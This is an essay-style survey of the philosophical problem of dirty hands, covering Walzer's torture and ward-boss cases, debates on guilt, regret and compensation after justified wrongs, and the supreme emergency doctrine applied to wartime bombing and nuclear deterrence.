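# Dirty hands: guilt and repair when leaders do wrong to prevent catastrophe

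## What it means to have dirty hands

In moral and political philosophy, a person has dirty hands when they rightly break a moral constraint but are still guilty of a wrong. A moral constraint is a rule against doing certain things to people, such as torturing them or killing the innocent, that holds even when breaking it would do more good. The usual examples are political leaders who can prevent a disaster only by doing something terrible to somebody, and do it.

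Niccolò Machiavelli told sixteenth-century rulers that they had to learn "how not to be good". The term "dirty hands" came later, from Jean-Paul Sartre's play *Dirty Hands*, in which the Communist leader Hoerderer says that he has plunged his arms into filth and blood up to the elbows, and asks whether anyone can govern innocently. The American political theorist Michael Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, answered that nobody can. He argued that an act of government may be exactly right by its consequences "and yet leave the man who does it guilty of a moral wrong". Most of the modern debate starts from that article, and Walzer (2023), in *Dirty Hands Revisited*, was still replying to its critics fifty years later.

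Walzer accepted that people can dirty their hands in private life too. He thought the problem was sharper in politics because politicians rule over us, use or threaten violence, and claim to act for us while also serving themselves.

### Two cases

Walzer built his argument on two invented cases. In one, a decent man is running in an election that he ought to win. To win, he needs the help of a dishonest ward boss, a local party organizer who controls votes. In return, the boss wants a say in who gets school construction contracts over the next four years. The candidate hates the idea, puts off his aides when they raise it, and refuses even to work out what the deal would do for his campaign.

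Walzer says the candidate's reluctance isn't very interesting if the ward boss merely makes him feel unclean, but he may have reasons for it. Some of his supporters back him because they believe he doesn't make such deals. He may suspect that his own ambition makes the deal tempting, or fear that deals like this will later stop him from achieving the things that made the campaign worthwhile. Or he may simply think the deal is dishonest. These scruples show that he is a good man, but Walzer thinks we should hope he overcomes them if the election matters enough. We want him to make the deal, rather than someone who would make it without a second thought.

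In the other, grimmer case, a politician wins office during a long colonial war by promising peace and decolonization, and goes straight to the colonial capital to open talks with the rebels. The city is in the middle of a terrorist campaign. His officials want his permission to torture a captured rebel leader who probably knows which apartment buildings contain bombs set to go off within twenty-four hours. The new leader believes that torture is always wrong, and said so often and angrily while campaigning. He gives the order anyway, to try to save the people who would otherwise die.

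Walzer says in a footnote that the captive may have argued against the bombings inside the rebel movement, and that even if he deserves punishment, he does not deserve torture. So nobody can say that he has lost his protection by his own conduct. In *Dirty Hands Defended*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2023) makes it a general condition that the victims in a true case of dirty hands have neither forfeited nor waived their rights.

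The difference in seriousness between school contracts and torture later caused problems for the idea. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, C. A. J. Coady doubts that much of what is called dirty hands in everyday politics is immoral at all. A prime minister who gives a post to a competent coalition partner over a better-qualified friend has done something disagreeable, but it is hardly comparable to torture. Walzer later narrowed the idea to what he called supreme emergency, a danger on the scale of the destruction of a people. The torture case has dominated the discussion, and it shows more clearly what defenders of the view must accept.

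### The paradox

"How can it be wrong to do what is right?" Walzer asked. Laid out in steps, the trouble is this:

1. All things considered, the leader ought to order the torture.
2. The order breaks a moral constraint that still binds him.
3. Anyone who breaks a binding constraint is guilty of a wrong.
4. So the leader is guilty of a wrong for doing what he ought to do.

Many philosophers think that nobody can consistently accept both the first step and the last. In an interview that Jeff Weintraub (2003) reposted as *Michael Walzer on just wars, politics, & moral responsibilities*, Walzer said that editors had often reprinted his article, mostly, he thought, as an example of philosophical incoherence. He was inclined to reply that the moral world is less tidy than most moral philosophers admit.

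Whether the idea of dirty hands is contradictory depends on how strongly it is stated. In Coady's strong version, its defender claims that the whole act, in its context, is both wrong and not wrong, rather than wrong in some respects and right in others. That does look like a contradiction. Eggert makes the weaker claim that a wrong act can be permissible in the circumstances without becoming any less wrong. Permissibility concerns what to do, while wrongness concerns what the act does to the victim, who still has a right not to suffer it, so the same order can be both permissible and wrong. This seems to make the view consistent, but it is weaker than the view Walzer wanted, since he called the leader guilty and Eggert is agnostic on whether people with dirty hands deserve blame.

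Both versions rely on a difference between overriding a rule and cancelling it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. If your friend lets you off, the promise is cancelled and you owe nothing. If you miss the lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital, you do the right thing, but you override a promise that is still in force, so you owe your friend at least an explanation. Walzer observed that people who override a moral rule don't treat it as "set aside, canceled, or annulled".

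For the same reason, he refused to write an exception for ticking bombs into the rule against torture. "Rules are rules, and exceptions are exceptions," he said in the interview that Weintraub reposted. If the rule allowed torture when a bomb was about to go off, the leader would not have broken it, and his hands would be clean.

### Justification, excuse and what remains

People who have done something that looks bad usually defend themselves with a justification or an excuse. In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) illustrates the difference with someone who has dropped a tea-tray. "Yes, but an emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, because the person admits dropping the tray but claims it was a good thing to do in the circumstances. "Yes, but there was a wasp" is an excuse, because the person admits that dropping it was bad but claims it isn't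 quite fair to hold them fully responsible.

Walzer adopted the distinction with slightly different wording. For him, a justification denies fault, while an excuse admits fault but pleads circumstances. He thought that people who break moral rules for good reasons tend to offer both at once. His example is Hamlet, who says while berating his mother that he must be cruel only to be kind. By saying "I must be cruel," Hamlet admits fault and pleads that he has no choice. By adding "to be kind," he offers a justification, but he still can't deny that he was cruel.

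For Austin, someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who excuses an act admits that it was bad but denies full responsibility. Walzer's leader does neither, because he admits both that the torture was bad and that he is fully responsible for it. He still maintains that he had to order it. Coady takes this as a sign that the idea of dirty hands is strained, since an act with a full justification needs no excuse. Eggert agrees that dirty hands fit awkwardly into Austin's distinction but does not count that against the idea.

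Moral remainder is what is left over after a justified breach, which covers both what the agent rightly feels and what the agent still owes. It includes guilt, apology, compensation and penance, and some of these can be present without the others. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites in a footnote, suggested in 1968 that someone who breaks a rule for good reasons may still have a duty to make reparations, but he did not call this guilt. A government could compensate the tortured captive for the rest of his life while insisting that no one had done anything to be guilty about, though Walzer would say that this response is incomplete without guilt.

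### Guilt and regret

Walzer argues that it isn't enough for the leader to feel terrible, and contrasts him with St. Augustine's melancholy soldier, who knows that his war is just but also that killing, even in a just war, is a terrible thing to do. Augustine did not think the soldier had done wrong, so sadness is all we can ask of him. The new leader, however, believes (as many of his supporters do) that torture is wrong. By giving the order "he committed a moral crime and he accepted a moral burden". Walzer expects him to acknowledge his guilt and bear it, and perhaps to repent and do penance.

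The contrast between the two men depends on whether they are guilty, and Walzer uses the example of a firing squad to separate this from whether they feel guilty. Officers sometimes load a few of the squad's rifles with blanks, so that no one knows whether he fired a fatal shot. Imagine a squad whose members think, correctly, that the execution is not wrong. They may still feel guilty, because the inhibition against killing is so strong. It is good if the blanks ease that feeling, since these men are innocent and have no reason to suffer. Now imagine a man who believes that the prisoner is innocent but joins the squad for some overriding political reason. If the blanks comfort him, he never took his own belief seriously. He is guilty because he agreed to take part, whether or not his own rifle held a blank.

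So a leader's visible anguish proves little. Critics of the idea of dirty hands also rely on the difference between feeling guilty and being guilty. Kai Nielsen, whose objections Coady reports, accepts that a leader who chooses the lesser evil will feel guilty, but argues that this feeling does not make the leader guilty.

### Rival views

Nielsen calls himself a weak consequentialist. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, is one of three positions that compete with the dirty hands view. Absolutists hold that some acts are forbidden whatever the results. Political realists hold that moral standards do not govern politics, or at least not relations between states. The table applies each position to the leader and the bombs, assuming that torture would save the people in the buildings.

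| View | Should he give the order? | Does he do wrong by giving it? | What follows for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty hands | Yes | Yes | He is guilty and has something to make good |
| Consequentialism | Yes | No | He may be distressed, but he owes nothing for a wrong |
| Absolutism | No | Yes | He is guilty as any torturer is |
| Political realism | Yes, if the interest of the state requires it | Morality does not apply | He answers for success or failure only |

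Of the rival views, realism is the easiest to confuse with dirty hands, because both let leaders do dreadful things for the state. Coady distinguishes them with two terms. Morality is *comprehensive* if it is relevant to every decision, and *dominant* if it defeats all other reasons wherever it is relevant. Realists tend to deny that it is comprehensive. E. H. Carr summarized the realist view as the claim that no ethical standards apply between states. On one reading, defenders of dirty hands accept that morality is comprehensive but deny that it is dominant, so in extreme cases something called necessity defeats it. On another reading, the conflict is within morality, between people's rights and the consequences for a whole community, and passages in Walzer's later work suggest this view. On both readings, the practical difference from realism is that a realist who sets morality aside does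 so without remorse.

Walzer calls his problem a dilemma throughout, but Coady thinks the word is misleading. In a moral dilemma, as philosophers use the term, morality counts equally against both options, and the agent is unjustified whichever one she takes. If a camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will die, neither choice is the right one. But in dirty hands cases, one option is always the "necessary" one. This fits Walzer's description of a leader who refuses that option. He stays innocent, which the mother cannot do, but he fails to do what is right judged by its consequences and may fail in the duties of his office.

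Eggert's view is harder to classify because she too defines a dilemma as a conflict in which neither duty overrides the other, yet she writes that in dirty hands cases a person commits a wrong whatever they do. If that is right, a leader who refused to order the torture would owe something to the victims of the bombs as well.

### Restraint or invitation

Coady's distinction matters in practice because an official in a true dilemma has no guidance on what to do, whereas on the dirty hands view he should go ahead and is guilty for doing so. Walzer wanted leaders who accept the rule against torture, are smart enough to know when to break it, and feel guilty afterwards because they believe in it. In the interview that Weintraub reposted, Walzer said that this guilt is "the only guarantee they can offer us" that they won't break the rule too often.

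This guarantee is weak. In 1973 Walzer conceded that hardly anyone is in a position to punish a politician for a breach of this kind, and he suspected that leaders who dwell on how much they suffer for their duty are sometimes hypocrites. Other people can also invoke the permission to do wrong without accepting the guilt that should come with it. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz cited Walzer's argument in defending torture in extreme cases, with a judge's warrant. Walzer would still have done whatever was necessary to find the bomb, but he did not want to generalize from such cases.

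An exceptional measure is an act against a grave danger that morality or law would forbid in ordinary times, such as torturing someone to find a bomb. Does accepting guilt restrain such measures or encourage them? Legal records, court judgments, cross-country data on emergency powers and the history of redress show what officials and institutions have done after breaking the rules. Experiments on guilt and penalties show how individuals behave, and surveys about leaders who do wrong to prevent disaster show what the public will accept.

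## Arguments about whether a justified wrong leaves a debt

Suppose a government has good evidence of a planned attack with a 2% chance of killing a million people. The plotters intend to use one of 400 people as an unwitting courier, and nobody can tell which one. Officials lock up all 400 for 60 days, which gives the police time to find the plotters and stop the attack. None of the 400 has done anything wrong, and the officials know it.

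Detaining 400 people for 60 days takes away 24,000 person-days of freedom, or about 66 years. It prevents 20,000 expected deaths (2% of a million), or one for every 1.2 days of detention. If that is enough to justify the detention, and warning or searching the 400 would not have worked, does the government still owe them anything?

Philosophers who think a justified wrong leaves a debt have meant different things by "debt". A minister who wronged detainees to prevent a catastrophe may feel regret or guilt. The government may owe the detainees money, an explanation or an apology. The minister may also deserve blame. Walzer wanted a leader who feels guilty, is guilty and has amends to make, so an argument for only one of these supports only part of his view.

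### Regret

The modern argument starts with *Ethical Consistency* (1965), in which the British philosopher Bernard Williams compared moral conflicts to conflicts between desires. Someone with two conflicting beliefs about when a train leaves will drop one of them entirely on seeing the timetable. Someone who wants both to go to the sea and to finish some work, and who stays to work, hasn't discovered that the other desire was false, and it may well come back as regret. Williams thought that moral claims are like desires in this way. His example was Agamemnon, the Greek king who sacrificed his daughter so that his fleet could sail to Troy. Even if Agamemnon chose correctly, the claim he decided against did not go away. Williams concluded that moral conflicts are "neither systematically avoidable, nor all soluble without remainder" (quoted in Tessman 2023, *When the Heavens Fall*).

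This raises a problem in logic, which the minister's case illustrates:

1. She ought to stop the attack.
2. She ought to leave the 400 people free.
3. If she ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both.
4. If she ought to do something, she can do it.
5. She can't do both.

These can't all be true. The usual response is that only one of the two duties was real. Williams instead rejected the third step, which logicians call the agglomeration rule. Rejecting it everywhere is drastic because the rule is usually harmless. For example, someone who ought to feed the cat and ought to lock the door ought to do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's picture of moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, and proposes that the rule should apply only on the condition that "ought implies can". Either solution allows the minister to have two conflicting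 duties without contradiction, but neither shows that she does have them.

Williams relied on regret to show that people do have such duties. Decent people feel it in conflicts like these even when they are sure that they chose correctly, and he thought it a misunderstanding of them to dismiss their regret as confused. Philippa Foot replied in *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983) that regret does not prove wrongdoing. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Coady gives the example of a parent who punishes a child by withdrawing privileges. The parent may rightly regret having to do it but has done nothing immoral. So even if regret is the appropriate response to certain conflicts, as Kahn holds in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy* (2011), it doesn't follow that the person who feels it did wrong. Fives (2024) objects that, even on his own terms, Williams still has to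 explain why anyone should feel regret about a reason that was overridden.

R. M. Hare, the best-known utilitarian critic of moral dilemmas, explained the feeling without appealing to a leftover duty. In *Moral Thinking* (1981) he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple, firm principles learned when young, such as not locking up the innocent. At the critical level, they use time and good information to work out which act would do the most good and which principles are worth teaching. Intuitive principles can conflict, but critical thinking gives one answer. On this view, the minister feels terrible because she was brought up well, and we should be glad, since people who shed such principles easily would mostly do harm by it.

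Walzer did not find it "at all comforting" to hear that moral dilemmas aren't real, and Zaibert (2023), in *The Non-Political Foundations of the Problem of Dirty Hands*, emphatically agrees. Zaibert adds that utilitarianism has trouble accommodating ordinary people's moral emotions. That seems a little unfair to Hare, who did accommodate them. However, a minister who accepted Hare's theory would have to think of her own guilt as both useful and mistaken. This is uncomfortable, but the discomfort isn't evidence that she owes anybody anything. If the feeling is the only evidence of a debt, Foot and Hare seem to have the stronger argument.

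### Which feeling fits

A further question is what the minister ought to feel. Williams later described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse than any bystander does, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Sussman (2014) compares it with remorse, which in the central cases means appreciating that one's own act was wrong and being moved by that to repair it. Only the person who acted can properly feel either, but agent-regret involves no presumption of fault.

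Neither quite suits the minister. Unlike the lorry driver, she acted on purpose when she locked those people up, but full remorse would imply that she should have let them go. Stephen de Wijze (2004) proposed an emotion for people in her position, which he called tragic remorse. It combines remorse for the violation with a recognition that terrible circumstances made it necessary. People who feel it are moved to justify themselves to those affected and repair what they can.

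De Wijze thinks that hands get dirty only in circumstances created by other people's evil, such as the plotters'. But suppose the 400 had been carrying a natural disease, and the minister had quarantined them for 60 days because of a 2% chance of the same million deaths. Nobody's evil would have created the circumstances, so on his view tragic remorse would be out of place, yet the 400 would have lost exactly as much. It would be odd if this weakened their claim to compensation, so what the minister should feel is a poor guide to what the government owes.

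### Duties that survive

W. D. Ross, writing 35 years before Williams, paid more attention to the duty than to the feeling. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, introduced the idea of a prima facie duty, a feature of an act that would make it a duty if nothing else mattered morally. Keeping a promise and relieving distress are examples. When such duties conflict, we have to judge which is more pressing, and that one becomes our actual duty. But Ross thought that people who rightly break a promise to help a stranger in trouble remain aware that the promise still counts. In the book that contains the essay, he adds that we feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and that we have a duty to make it up somehow to the person we let down.

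That passage separates things that later writers often confused. It combines a mild feeling with a real debt and leaves out guilt.

It also fits badly with the rest of the theory. Ross bases the duty of reparation on "a previous wrongful act", but breaking the promise was not wrongful. He even says that a prima facie duty is not strictly a duty. Why should failing to do something that wasn't, in the end, your duty leave you with a new one? The most natural answer is that the reasons behind the old duty still apply. You promised your friend some of your time, and after you fail to give it, the same promise gives you a reason to do the next best thing. The reasons for leaving the 400 free had to do with their work, their families and their good names. Those reasons still apply when the guards open the doors on the sixty-first day, and the government can now act on them.

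Robert Nozick, in *Moral Complications and Moral Structures* (1968), tried to specify when such debts arise. In his scheme, acts have wrong-making features, such as harming the innocent, and right-making features, such as preventing deaths. An act is permissible when its right-making features override its wrong-making ones. But Nozick suggested that the person who does it may still have to make reparations or amends to those it harms, or at least explain. Failing to do so is a further wrong-making feature of the whole course of action, so locking up 400 people and saying nothing is worse than locking them up and paying them. Other reasons can override this duty too, for instance if explaining would be too dangerous. The government might keep quiet for a time to protect an informant, but it is hard to see how that could excuse it from ever paying.

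Nozick believed that a duty to make amends never comes alone. Wherever it exists, the act would also have been impermissible if a suitable alternative had been available. Write W for the moral weight of an act's wrong-making features and R for that of its right-making ones. The detention, A, may pass the simple test that R(A) is greater than W(A). It is still impermissible if there is an alternative, B, that passes the same test, involves much less wrong, and satisfies

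W(A) − W(B) > R(A) − R(B).

Switching to B would prevent more wrong than the good it would sacrifice, though he complicates this for longer courses of action. If 20 days of detention would have worked just as well, the other 16,000 person-days achieved nothing, so giving them up would have sacrificed no good.

Five years before Walzer's article, Nozick also considered officials who torture a terrorist to learn about a plot. He assumes the torture is permissible if they use the information to save many innocent lives. If they merely file the information away, the torture was impermissible. Similarly, a government that held the 400 and then made no effort to look for the plotters would have no justification. The detainees would have a plain grievance, and explaining it would not require a theory of moral remainder.

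Nozick found cases of good Samaritans hard. If you damage a stranger's property because it is the only way to save someone's life, he thought you may owe the stranger only an explanation. In a footnote, he raises the possibility that the person you saved should pay. He also thought the duty to make amends is probably stronger when an act achieves some good than when it prevents a harm. Both points matter for the minister, who was preventing a harm and acting for other people. She might owe the 400 an explanation, while the people she protected owe them the money. At $200 for each day of detention, the total would be $4.8 million, or less than five dollars for each of the million people at risk.

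### The cabin

The best-known argument for a debt comes from Feinberg's (1977) lecture *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. A hiker in the mountains is caught in a blizzard that threatens her life. She finds a locked cabin, breaks a window and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Surely she may do all this, but almost everyone would also agree that she owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

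Feinberg argues that this debt makes sense only if the owner's right was still in force. The person who infringed that right has to pay him for the same reason that people have to repay loans. If the owner had no right in the circumstances, she might offer him sympathy or charity, but she wouldn't owe him compensation.

He described the case using a distinction Judith Jarvis Thomson had drawn in a lecture the year before, published as *Self-Defense and Rights* (1977). Acting against a right infringes it, and the infringement is a violation only if the act is wrong. The hiker infringes the owner's right without violating it.

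Feinberg considers two ways of denying that she infringed the owner's right. One could argue that the owner had only a prima facie right, which the emergency defeated, or that his right, if fully stated, would contain an exception for blizzards. Feinberg answers that both views conflict with how most of us understand such rights, and that neither explains the debt. He adds that a full statement of a basic right such as the right to life would take at least a book, that nobody has written it, and that people who readily agree on the short version would quarrel over the long one.

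But a defender of fully written-out rights can reasonably reply that the owner's right forbids anyone to use the cabin except in an emergency and on condition of paying afterwards. The hiker who pays has then kept to the terms and infringed nothing, just like someone who pays for bread. It is also unclear why she should pay at all. If the owner had been at home and had barred the door, he would have wronged her, so she seems to have had a right to come in, and we don't usually pay people for letting us do what we have a right to do. Perhaps she had a right to use the cabin but not to leave him with the cost. The cabin case is therefore better evidence that she owes a debt than for any particular explanation of why she owes it.

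Unlike cabins and furniture, 60 days of a person's life can't be replaced. Feinberg uses an example from Thomson's lecture that is closer to the detention. An aggressor drives a tank at you with an innocent child tied to the front. You have an anti-tank gun and nowhere to hide, so you fire and kill them both. You owe nothing to the aggressor's heirs, but you have infringed the child's right to life and have "a strong obligation to set things straight somehow with her parents".

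Some philosophers would find a moral remainder even when the person who suffers is guilty. Zaibert regards all punishment as a case of dirty hands because it deliberately makes somebody suffer. A judge may well find it hard to pass a justified sentence, but the claim that she owes the prisoner compensation is much less plausible. She may therefore be troubled by the sentence without owing a debt for it.

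The cabin case is the reverse. Nobody thinks the hiker should do penance, and on Thomson's definition she hasn't acted wrongly. If the detention is like the cabin, the 400 have a claim to compensation and the minister has nothing to repent of. But Feinberg does say the hiker might suitably express regret for the damage and gratitude to the owner. Gratitude to the 400 is easy to forget, though they unwillingly gave up two months for other people's safety.

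### Losses that nothing makes up for

Compensation can put the owner of a broken window back roughly where he was, but it can't do that for a detainee whose mother died in the seventh week of detention. Tessman builds her theory around losses of this kind. She calls a moral requirement negotiable if something else can replace what is lost, or if the loss is one people should expect to bear in an ordinary life and the benefits make up for it. A conflict can cancel a negotiable requirement. If neither condition holds, the requirement is non-negotiable and remains binding even when nobody can meet it, and anyone who doesn't meet it has failed morally.

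Tessman's view rejects the fourth step in the minister's puzzle, the principle that "ought" implies "can", whereas Williams rejected the third. Remainders are also rarer on her view. If you break a trivial promise to help someone in serious need, she thinks no one should be troubled by it. Ross and Nozick thought that you would still have something to make up or explain.

To explain how we know that a requirement is non-negotiable, Tessman appeals to the experience of finding an act unthinkable, a verdict people reach by intuition, without reasoning. Foot's objection seems to apply again, since a strong sense that one must not do something is still only a feeling. Tessman answers that societies construct moral requirements, so a shared sense of the unthinkable helps to create the requirement, which then binds even people who don't feel it. This answer offers little to persuade readers who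 think that morality exists independently of society.

Tessman also thinks the minister faces two separate questions. From an impersonal point of view, the minister can ask what ought to happen, and 1.2 days of detention for each expected death looks easy to justify. She can also ask what she ought to do to the people in front of her, and the answer is that she ought not to lock them up. Tessman argues that the minister has no way to weigh one answer against the other. Her hands get dirty when she acts on the impersonal answer. Two months away might be an ordinary kind of loss for some of the detainees, but it probably isn't for the one whose mother died.

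Michael Stocker, in *Plural and Conflicting Values* (1990), defended another account of how the wrong persists. Critics say that the dirty hands view counts the same thing twice. If the wrong of the detention has a weight of 3 and the deaths prevented have a weight of 10, the balance is 7 in favour. That balance already includes the wrong, so counting it again looks like a mistake. Stocker accepted that he was double-counting but denied that this was a mistake. The wrong counts once when the minister decides what to do. It counts again when she or anyone else considers what she did, because a bad feature of an act can deserve attention even after the decision has taken it into account. This second count doesn't reduce the 7 or imply that she should have chosen differently.

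This makes sense and helps explain why the 400 might want to hear the minister say plainly what she did to them. But neither Stocker's argument nor Tessman's shows that she deserves blame. We normally blame people for something they should have done differently, and on the dirty hands view she should have done nothing differently. Blaming her for a failure she could not avoid is even stranger. Nielsen's distinction between feeling guilty and being guilty is strongest here. A defender of Walzer can reply that she acted knowingly and on purpose against people with a right to be left alone, so they can demand that she answer to them. That seems true, but having to answer for an act is not the same as being at fault for it. Fault would be much easier to establish if she had ignored warnings a year earlier, when a few guards would have been enough, because she would then deserve blame for the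 neglect.

### What each theory implies for the 400

None of these philosophers discussed this example, so the table applies their views to it. It assumes throughout that the detention was justified.

| View | What the detainees should get | From whom | Is the minister guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | Whatever payment would do the most good | Whoever can pay with the best results | No, though it is good that she feels guilty |
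| Ross | Something to make up for the lost days | The government that detained them | No; she should feel compunction |
| Nozick | An explanation, and probably reparations | The officials, or perhaps the people they protected | He leaves this aside |
| Feinberg and Thomson | Compensation; Feinberg would add regret and thanks | The government, which infringed their rights | No |
| De Wijze | A justification, and repair as far as possible | The minister | Not in the ordinary sense, but she should feel tragic remorse |
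| Tessman | Recognition that she failed those whose loss nothing can make up for | The minister | She failed morally, which need not mean that she deserves blame |
| Walzer | An admission of guilt, and perhaps penance | The minister personally | Yes |

Most of these views support giving the detainees something, but they differ over whether the claim belongs to the detainees. If $4.8 million would do more good in a children's hospital, and leaving the 400 detainees unpaid would have no bad effects, Hare's view would require sending the money to the hospital. For Feinberg, this would be like the hiker giving the price of the furniture to charity and telling the owner that it had gone to a better cause. Only the owner could agree to that or let her off altogether.

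The 400 could release the government from its debt too. Suppose every one of them took the money, listened to the explanation and said they would have signed the same order. They would have no further claim, but Walzer's leader would still be guilty, and the arguments for compensation don't explain why.

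## Arguments about how grave and how certain the danger must be

In 1973 Walzer treated dirty hands as a normal hazard of politics. He wrote that it is easy to get them "and it is often right to do so", and his examples ranged from a crooked school contract to bombs in a few apartment buildings. Four years later, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, he allowed deliberate attacks on innocent people only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. His essay "Emergency Ethics" (2004) made supreme emergency the test for dirty hands in general. Coady, who traces the change in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the later rule that dirty hands are impermissible "when anything less than the ongoingness of the community is at stake".

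Read strictly, this rule forbids what the leader does in both of Walzer's original cases, since a few hidden bombs don't threaten a people's existence. Even the plot that seemed to justify detaining 400 innocent people might not be grave enough in a large country. But Walzer may not have meant the rule so strictly, since he told his interviewer he would still do whatever was necessary to find the bomb.

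### Two tests

Walzer defines a supreme emergency as a danger that is both imminent and extreme, and that a country has no other means of resisting. The likely loss of a border province next week would not be extreme enough to qualify, and the growth of a murderous regime that might attack in twenty years would be too distant a threat.

Walzer insisted that the danger be both imminent and grave because leaders at war tend to call every crisis desperate. The British politician Stanley Baldwin argued in 1932 that no treaty would prevent bombing, since a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has. Walzer answered that whether such bombing is justified depends on what defeat would bring. A defeated country may lose territory, pay reparations or see millions of its people murdered, and he thought that only a disaster like mass murder could justify killing the innocent.

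His main example is the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. For two years after France fell in 1940, German armies won almost everywhere, and Britain could strike Germany itself only with bombers. These could operate effectively only at night. A 1941 study found that only a third of the planes that attacked their targets dropped their bombs within five miles of the aiming point. Britain therefore had to bomb whole cities or suspend its offensive. By early 1942 its crews had orders to aim at built-up areas rather than dockyards or aircraft factories.

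Walzer described the decision to bomb German cities as a wager of a definite crime against an evil that was "immeasurably awful". He thought British leaders could defend it if they had studied the case closely, taken the best advice, looked for alternatives and stayed calm. But in July 1942 Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. Walzer thought the bombing of cities should have stopped then, but it went on until the spring of 1945. The raids killed about 300,000 Germans. Most were civilians, and the great majority of those civilians died after the emergency was over.

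Writers disagree about when Britain's supreme emergency ended. Coady takes Walzer to mean roughly the end of 1941, while Primoratz (2011) writes in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that the British government still feared defeat in early 1942. On either date, the bombing continued for more than two and a half years too long.

The philosopher Brian Orend thinks Walzer should have called the early bombing wrong but excusable. He compares a threatened nation to a man who, in terror of an attacker, grabs a bystander as a human shield. Primoratz replies that governments don't decide this way. Committees weigh such a policy against its alternatives, and they would exclude any leader who behaved like a terrified animal. This is convincing, but it also makes a supreme emergency look less like an emergency, because leaders who have months to deliberate can also use that time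 to search for another way.

### Thresholds

Threshold deontology is the view that moral constraints hold until the harm to be prevented passes some very high threshold. Suppose the threshold for killing 1,000 innocent people is a million deaths. On this view, a leader must not kill them to save 900,000 people but may kill them to save 1.1 million, and would do nothing wrong in the second case.

Walzer's view differs in two ways. He thinks the leader wrongs the victims whether or not the danger passes the threshold. He also thinks the threshold depends on the kind of loss the danger involves. He doubts that it is a number of deaths, because a nation of fifty million would then be allowed to kill more innocent people to survive than a nation of one million would.

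Coady suspects that defenders of dirty hands want to reject absolute prohibitions but still speak as though they accepted them. If the ban on killing the innocent can be overridden when enough is at stake, it is odd to speak afterwards as though it never can be. The victims' claims can explain why leaders owe compensation even if the ban isn't absolute, but they don't explain guilt, so Coady's suspicion seems fair about guilt.

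Absolutists can also answer that their opponents hold absolute rules themselves. Utilitarians, for example, allow no exceptions to the rule that one should bring about the best results. Coady finds it at least as plausible that torture is always wrong. Primoratz stops just short of absolutism. He keeps the structure of Walzer's view but makes it much less permissive, and calls the deliberate killing of civilians "almost absolutely wrong".

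Walzer's later, narrower rule permits fewer atrocities than his earlier one, but it also lets more leaders think that their hands are clean. Neu (2014), in *The supreme emergency of war*, argues that Walzer is mistaken to apply dirty hands only to intentional killing and not to killing that leaders merely foresee. Allied crews who bombed military targets in occupied France, for example, killed many French civilians without aiming at them.

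### Whose survival

Walzer sometimes writes about a threat to the lives of a community's members and sometimes about a threat to its way of life. Coady objects that these are very different losses. Conquerors who close newspapers and restrict worship do serious harm, but throughout history occupied communities have adapted, and some have flourished. It isn't obvious that anyone may slaughter innocent people to avoid such harm.

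The objection affects Walzer's main example, because Coady thinks a Nazi victory would probably not have meant genocide for the British. The best defence is that Britain seemed to be the last obstacle to Nazi rule over most of Europe. As Primoratz says, that rule would have meant extermination for some peoples and something very like slavery for others. This defence saves the example but changes the doctrine, because the people facing the emergency are then those the Nazis meant to kill. Any state able to prevent a genocide might claim the same permission, whether or not its own people were in danger.

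Coady also thinks that Walzer favours states. Walzer denied that individuals may attack bystanders to save their own lives, but he thought communities have wider rights in an emergency. He admitted, "I am not sure that I can account for the difference." His best explanation was that people can bear to live in a world with occasional murders but not in one where whole peoples are massacred. Coady replies that the family of any murder victim may find life unbearable. A mother trying to keep her children alive in a refugee camp could plead necessity as plausibly as any government.

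Walzer dismissed stateless terrorist groups' claims to have no alternative, writing that last resort "has only a notional finality", but he showed no such scepticism when governments made the same claim. He later conceded that terrorism might be justified against genocidal oppression. In 2006 he called it only excusable. His example was a hypothetical one, in which Jewish militants in the 1940s attacked German civilians and had some chance of stopping the mass murder of the Jews. *Terrorism, Supreme Emergency and Killing the Innocent* (Schwenkenbecher 2009) argues that the supreme emergency exemption can justify terrorism against innocent people.

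Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer, arguing that the doctrine is "tightly cabined" and consistent with the value he places on political community. That may be true, but Coady objects to the value itself. If the destruction of a people is what matters, it can't also matter whether they have a government, which the Jews of Europe in 1942 did not.

### Emergencies that don't end

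Nuclear deterrence is Walzer's own example of a permanent emergency. A government that threatens to destroy an enemy's cities in reply to a nuclear attack intends to kill millions of innocent people if attacked. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared this to making drivers careful by tying babies to their bumpers. Walzer thought the comparison was flawed because the babies would suffer terribly, while people in the threatened cities lead normal lives. But he agreed with Ramsey that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do.

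Ramsey hoped to avoid the problem by having governments aim only at military targets, since the civilian deaths those strikes would still cause would be enough to deter the enemy. Walzer answered that a government can't rely on those deaths to frighten its enemy and also treat them as a side effect. He concluded that deterrence was immoral but, for the moment, necessary.

The test of imminence is hard to apply to nuclear deterrence. Suppose that without deterrence the chance of a nuclear attack would be 1% a year. An attack would not be imminent in any given year, but the chance over fifty years would be about 40%, which it seems reasonable to take seriously. However, if the danger never passes, the exception never ends, whereas Walzer could say that the bombing of German cities should have stopped in 1942 because the danger had passed.

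Walzer thought people accepted deterrence because it was easy. He expected that nobody would have put up with it for long if governments had needed to lock up millions of people to maintain it, or kill some from time to time to show they were serious. He also made it a condition that governments look for other ways to keep the peace and take risks to reach them, but he set no deadline. Nearly fifty years later, several states still rely on deterrence.

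### Distant and improbable dangers

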